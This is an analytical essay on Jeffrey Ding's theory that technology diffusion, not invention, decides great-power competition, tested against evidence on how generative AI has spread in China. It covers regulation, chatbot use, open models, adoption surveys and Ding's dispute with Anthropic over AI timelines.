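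Ding thought that firms could not skip straight to the latest generation of the technologies with the largest effect on productivity, such as cloud computing, industrial robots and industrial software. They have to invest in the earlier generations and build up expertise gradually. They also need skilled staff. Almost anyone can pay for lunch with a phone, but a factory that buys robots needs people who can install them, program them and rearrange the work around them.

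Ding expected AI to follow the same pattern as cloud computing and robots mainly because of this need for skilled staff. He meant people who could adapt someone else's language model to a particular task, which takes far less skill than training one from scratch. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that his preliminary research suggested a large "implementation gap" in making language models affordable for small and medium-sized Chinese businesses. He also cited an index that put American firms' average rate of cloud adoption in 2018 at over 85 per cent, more than double the Chinese rate.

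The comparison with robots is reasonable, but language models belong partly to both groups. A company needs engineers to build one into its accounting system, but an employee who wants help with a letter can ask for it in ordinary Chinese, much as a shopper uses WeChat. Ding's reasoning applies best to the uses that need engineers, which probably also bring most of the productivity gains.

Ding's remarks on censorship suggest that it could both slow diffusion and help it. Because the government holds companies responsible for politically sensitive content, he expected them to avoid public chatbots and concentrate on products for businesses. Later in the interview he agreed that a lack of consumer products would slow diffusion. But his own theory is about the use of technology in production, so a push towards business products ought to help.

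Ding also said that open-source techniques, which speed up diffusion, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". This is puzzling, because in his next answer he said that the vast majority of Chinese researchers used PyTorch and TensorFlow, two American open-source toolkits for building AI. Perhaps he meant open models. If so, that changed within two years, when DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model.

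### Counting the universities

As evidence on skilled staff, Ding cited the number of universities that could train an average AI engineer. A university qualified if at least one of its researchers had published a paper at a leading AI conference. He told Asterisk he believed "about 100" Chinese universities and "about 400" American ones met this standard, and said he had recently presented the data to the commission.

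The figures in his February testimony are 29 and 159. They cover 2020 and 2021 and come from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. There seems to be no published explanation for the difference. Most likely Ding misremembered the numbers in the interview, because he gave the Senate committee 29 and 159 three months later and used them again in his 2024 essay. The difference did not help his case, since the United States has four times as many qualifying universities as China by the interview's numbers and five and a half times as many by the testimony's.

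This is a strange measure for Ding to choose, because he objects to judging countries by their research papers but uses papers at elite conferences to estimate how many ordinary engineers a country can train. A university can teach students to adapt a model without employing anyone who publishes at these conferences. The measure also doesn't account for how many students each university has, and it leaves out most of the vocational and community colleges that Ding wants governments to support.

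Ding's better evidence is China's spending on education. He told Asterisk that the government can simply order more spending on research but has been much less successful at widening technical education. According to his testimony, in 2018 China spent a smaller share of GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research. The pattern still held in WIPO's 2024 data, where China ranked 14th for research spending, at 2.4 per cent of GDP, and 95th for education spending, at 3.3 per cent.

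China had begun to respond. The education ministry approved an AI degree in 2018, and universities around the country quickly adopted it. In a survey published in February 2021, 7 per cent of respondents in computer vision, including students, had already studied it. Ding told the commission that it was too early to judge such efforts.

### Objections to the theory

The fullest scholarly criticism of Ding's book is a review roundtable, Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), to which Ding replied. The reviewers largely agreed with him that scholars had paid too much attention to which country dominates the newest industries, but they doubted how much his alternative can explain or predict.

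Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thought the theory explains the past but is little use in the present, because nobody can tell which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If green energy ends up more widely used than AI, countries will need different institutions to spread it. Ding replied that researchers can make a reasonable early guess, for instance by counting how many classes of patents contain a technology's vocabulary.

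Drezner also complained that no politician plans for a change that takes decades. Ding offered the workforce programmes in America's CHIPS and Science Act as an exception, then said more or less that his job was to find the answer and politicians' job was to act on it. The long delay makes the theory hard to test. If AI takes as long as electricity did, a boom or a slump in China in 2026 would be almost no evidence for or against Ding's theory, and for now observers can only check whether firms are adopting AI.

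Wei and Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, asked exactly which institutions make diffusion work. They worried that Ding identifies good training systems by where technology spread, which would make the argument circular. He conceded that he had not specified the institutions, because they had varied too much, from night lectures for mechanics in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third, although all of them widened the pool of engineers. This makes his forecast about China rather vulnerable to their objection, since it depends on judging a training system before the results are known.

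The sharpest disagreement was over Japan. In the book, Ding argues that despite its success in consumer electronics and semiconductor components, Japan failed to overtake the United States because it was slower to spread computers through its economy. He blames a shortage of software engineers. Kang, of the University of Southern California, thought population was a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher output per person to match its total output. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the output per person to do the same.

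Ding answered that a great power needs an economy that is both large and efficient, so population cannot make up for low productivity. He added that Japan had been a real challenger because its GDP reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 per cent. This is a good reply on Japan, but on China the two are partly arguing about definitions, because Kang's arithmetic is correct if total output is what counts. Kang also noted that Ding's own book attributes 78 per cent of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 to rising efficiency, which is surprising if China is bad at absorbing technology. Ding did not respond to this, but much of the gain may have come from market reforms and from workers leaving farms.

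Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might break the historical pattern by replacing workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. Ding's reply did not address this either. It is probably the most important question for his forecast, because he expected China to struggle with too few engineers, and AI that can do an engineer's work would make that shortage matter less.

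## Has AI spread through China as Ding expected?

Most of Ding's forecasts in the Asterisk interview were about how AI would spread, and the first result came soon afterward.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that generates text, images and other content. The draft, which DigiChina published in translation as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), requires that everything a model generates be true and that developers ensure the accuracy and objectivity of their training data. No developer who trains a model on a large part of the internet can meet these requirements.

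Ding was asked whether such rules could cripple Chinese labs. He said regulators often soften their drafts, as they had with an earlier requirement to store data inside China, and would probably do so again. The final measures came out in July. Sun and Zeng compare them with the draft in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and most of the changes favour developers.

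| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is accurate and objective | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Use that is not public | Coverage unclear | Exempt |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden content | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it and report it at once |
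| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension |

A few provisions became stricter. Inspectors can now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, whereas the draft required only descriptions. The measures also cover foreign services that people in China can access. But Ding was right about the general direction. Sun and Zeng think comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and from research institutes close to the ministries, influenced the revisions.

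Ding had also thought that the draft's special duties for services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" would survive. The final measures kept both phrases.

### Censorship and chatbots

Because of those duties, Ding expected companies to prefer business products to public chatbots. Training cannot guarantee that a model never mentions Tiananmen Square, so a Chinese developer also has to filter the model's answers, which OpenAI does not have to do.

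Baidu, Alibaba and others did at first hold back their chatbots from the public until Beijing had settled the rules and approved their products, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023). The exemption for private use also gave them the incentive Ding had described. On 31 August 2023, Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone, and DW's *China* (2023) reports that Baichuan and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, did the same with their chatbots. Within a week, eleven companies had approval.

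By the end of October 2026, developers had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features that run on those models had been registered with local offices.

Chatbots are now among the most popular apps in China. QuestMobile, which tracks phone app use, counted 382 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao in May, 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). By September, Doubao had 419 million users, who opened it an average of 72 times a month, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). The state-run China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) counts more than 700 million generative AI users, over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in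 China exceed 700 million* (2026).

So Ding was wrong about chatbots, although the censorship was as strict as he expected. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) says that journalists and researchers who tested Ernie Bot in its first months found the early worries about censorship justified. He probably overestimated how much censorship would hold chatbots back. ByteDance and Alibaba had been censoring huge platforms for years, and most users evidently put up with chatbots that avoid certain subjects. CNNIC found that 76 per cent of users ask generative AI questions, 48 per cent use it for images or video, and 38 per cent use it to work on text, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

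The companies were also able to serve both consumers and businesses. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) put Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy at more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work at over 8 million. WorkBuddy's sales were running at more than $500 million a year, twice those of Tencent's seven-year-old video-call service.

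The popularity of chatbots is only weak evidence against Ding's larger argument, because he always accepted that consumer technology spreads quickly in China. His doubts were about how quickly technology spreads through factories and offices.

### Open models abroad and at home

Ding's claim that open-source techniques were not available to Chinese companies was already doubtful when he made it. His survey with Xiao, published two months earlier, had listed two open Chinese models, the language model GLM-130B and the video generator CogVideo. Many Chinese labs also built their first chatbots on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

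Within two years Chinese developers no longer needed Llama. Alibaba's Qwen models found users around the world, DeepSeek released R1, and Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing the weights of some of its best ones. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), explains that open models attract users, to whom developers hope to sell cloud services and support.

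Foreign demand for these models shows up on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models and publishes how many tokens, or fragments of text, each model handles. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026 and were handling more than four times as many tokens by July. It credits their low prices and names Airbnb, DoorDash and Siemens as adopters. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. It processes about 3 trillion tokens a day, according to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, while Google's Gemini was processing about 14 trillion a day for outside developers in late 2025. In Ding's terms, Airbnb's use of a Chinese model is also a success for both China's innovation capacity and America's diffusion capacity.

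In China, open models appeal to companies that don't want their data to leave the company. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* calls this a paradox because companies choose open models to keep their own systems closed. Cost probably matters even more, since developers have been cutting prices to win customers.

In early 2025 many Chinese organisations sought "all-in-one machines", servers sold with DeepSeek's model already installed. Western commentators read the rush as a sign that China was spreading AI through its hospitals, local governments and armed forces. In ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding later translated an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone about what became of the machines. According to the article, they were "things of the past" four months after the craze began. Some ran only smaller models trained on DeepSeek's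 answers, and buyers often could not update the software without replacing the hardware. Many buyers had mainly wanted the publicity. Other organisations asked about the machines but gave up when they realised they had nobody who could maintain one.

This is some of the best evidence for Ding's view, because the shortage of skilled people remained even after DeepSeek had made the model free. But it covers only one product, and a company that gave up on the machines could rent the same model from a cloud provider.

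### How many firms use AI?

Ding's main forecast was that AI would spread through Chinese business as slowly as cloud computing and industrial robots had. He has not changed his mind since DeepSeek's success. Two months after the company released R1, he made the same general argument to Kuo (2025) in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*

The forecast is hard to assess because the two countries measure different things. For the United States, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports on a survey of businesses, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports on one of senior executives. For China, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) quotes the industry minister, China Daily (2025) reports on a survey by the consultancy Accenture, and China Innovation Watch (2026) repeats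 figures that China's planning agency took from the market researcher IDC.

| Country | What the figure covers | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Businesses nationwide, surveyed every two weeks | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17 to 20% |
| United States | Firms whose chief executives or senior finance managers replied | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
| China | Manufacturers above a minimum turnover | End of 2025 | Over 30% |
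| China | Companies that told Accenture they use generative AI at scale | July 2025 | 46% |
| China | "Industrial AI penetration", from IDC | 2025 | 47.5%, up from 9.6% a year earlier |

The two American figures differ by a factor of about four, although they cover nearly the same time. Most American businesses are very small, and the Census Bureau found that those with at least 20 employees use AI the most, so a survey mainly of larger firms will show far more use. Surveys can also ask workers instead of businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 41 per cent of workers were using generative AI in their jobs in November 2025.

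The Chinese figures are also inconsistent. IDC reports a fivefold rise in one year, which looks more like a change of definition than a change in Chinese factories and is hard to reconcile with the minister's figure. With figures this inconsistent, someone could use the table to argue that either country is ahead.

Ding has been careful with such numbers, even when they supported his view. In 2025 he translated a Chinese article that put AI adoption at 78 per cent among American companies and no more than 15 per cent among Chinese ones. He traced the American figure to the consultancy McKinsey, but wrote in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* that he could not confirm the Chinese one.

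Ding was less careful about cloud computing. In May 2026 he wrote in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that cloud adoption across all Chinese businesses is half the American rate. He did not say what year the figure was from, and it closely resembles the 2018 comparison he gave the Senate committee in 2023. If it is the same comparison, it predates the boom in language models.

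Robots were a poor comparison. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, more than the rest of the world combined and over eight times as many as the United States. China also has several times as many factory workers as the United States, so the difference per worker is much smaller. Even so, if AI spreads as industrial robots have, China will not do badly.

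The government is trying to speed up the spread of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI in every part of the economy and society. It aims for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. These are targets for use, which Ding wanted governments to pay attention to, but a country could meet them with AI phones while its factories work as before. In the same period, China's leaders have promised to raise research spending by at least 7 per cent a year, Fortune (2026) reports, and Ding thinks the government is good at hitting research targets.

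### The case that China is ahead

Some analysts believe China already uses AI more than the United States does. They can point to the number of tokens it processes. A senior official at the National Bureau of Statistics said China processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over 40 per cent more than at the end of 2025, according to TechNode (2026). That is ten times what Gemini was processing for outside developers a few months earlier.

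The comparison favors China because it sets a whole country against a single service from one company. It is also unclear where all the tokens come from. The Shanghai University of Finance and Economics article adds up the tokens from the big Chinese cloud platforms and finds that they fall far short of the total. The rest may come from companies that run models on their own machines, which would count against Ding's forecast, but the total doesn't show who used the tokens or whether they got anything useful done.

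Chinese companies also do well in consultants' surveys. In Accenture's survey, they were 11 percentage points more likely than the global average to use AI to connect their business processes. PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026) ranks them first in the world for "AI fitness", and finds that they use AI to work with other industries about 2.3 times as often as companies elsewhere. But consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and the companies that answer their surveys are probably keener on AI than most. Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, argues that China is spreading AI faster than the United States but earning less from it.

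By CNNIC's count, the share of China's population using AI rose from 42.8 per cent in December 2025 to over half in June 2026. China Innovation Watch gives the American rate as 54.6 per cent, so the two countries may now be about level. But The Wire China reports that Microsoft put Chinese use at only 16.3 per cent in 2025, and argues that China trails other developed markets. It is hard to count people who use adapted open models, and to tell whether someone chose to use AI or merely opened an app that contains it.

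AI use in manufacturing, which matters more for Ding's theory, is growing from a low base. CAICT found that production accounted for 25.9 per cent of AI applications in 2025, up from 19.9 per cent the year before. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, describes this as an early stage in which data and engineering are becoming the main constraints. Ding had predicted a shortage of engineering skill.

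### Weeks or decades?

Adoption rates matter less if AI will change the world within two years. Anthropic published roughly this argument on 14 May 2026, and Ding criticized it in his newsletter later that month.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) expects "transformative" AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by 2028. In one of the paper's two scenarios, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, and the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington does not act, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI so successfully that it gains more from slightly weaker models than its rivals do from better ones. Like Ding, the paper treats adoption as a separate contest from invention, but it considers the quality of the models more important than adoption.

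Ding disputed Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". He answered that he had studied more than ten general-purpose technologies for his book and that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also made fun of the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in January 2025 had expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. In Ding's experience, people have been saying since 2017 that it is two years away.

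The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of change. An army could install a better program for finding software flaws in a few weeks and still need twenty years to reorganise itself around AI. Anthropic's example was of adopting a better tool. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is fast, but they are expert programmers who had early access to the model, and Ding would expect people like them to adopt it first.

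Ding also rejected the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were as good as America's. He cited the cloud figure and a forthcoming paper of his own, which finds that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industries. His criticism is a little too strong, because Anthropic presented Chinese success at adoption as one possible future and Ding treated it as an assumption. But Anthropic's paper gives little evidence that "AI Plus" would work so well, and Ding has at least tried to measure how technology spreads in China.

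The disagreement over timing affects policy. If the next two years are decisive, it makes sense to deny China chips now and worry about the consequences later. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, those consequences could take effect in the meantime. Ding lists two: China will build its own advanced chips sooner, and chip companies will rearrange their supply chains to escape American control.

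The strongest objection to Ding is that AI may speed up its own development. Anthropic expects AI to do a growing share of the research behind new models, and so expects an early lead to grow. Electricity could not design better generators or show factory owners where to put their motors. A reader who admired Ding's book complained in a comment on the newsletter that, apart from one sentence, Ding had dismissed this possibility.

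Ding had addressed this point in a paragraph. He accepted that AI might differ from earlier technologies in this way, then described an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product using only code written by AI. For some time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment, telling the agents what to aim for and setting up ways to check on them. Ding argued that if three engineers at OpenAI had to change their work that much, a whole economy or army would need a long time to adapt.

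The example can also support Anthropic's view. The three engineers finished their product, and better models may leave less to clean up on Fridays. Ding's reply is strongest for organisations that are slow for reasons AI cannot fix, such as a hospital's legal liability or a ministry's rules. It is weaker for the companies that gave up on DeepSeek's machines in 2025, because a model that could maintain itself would have solved their problem.
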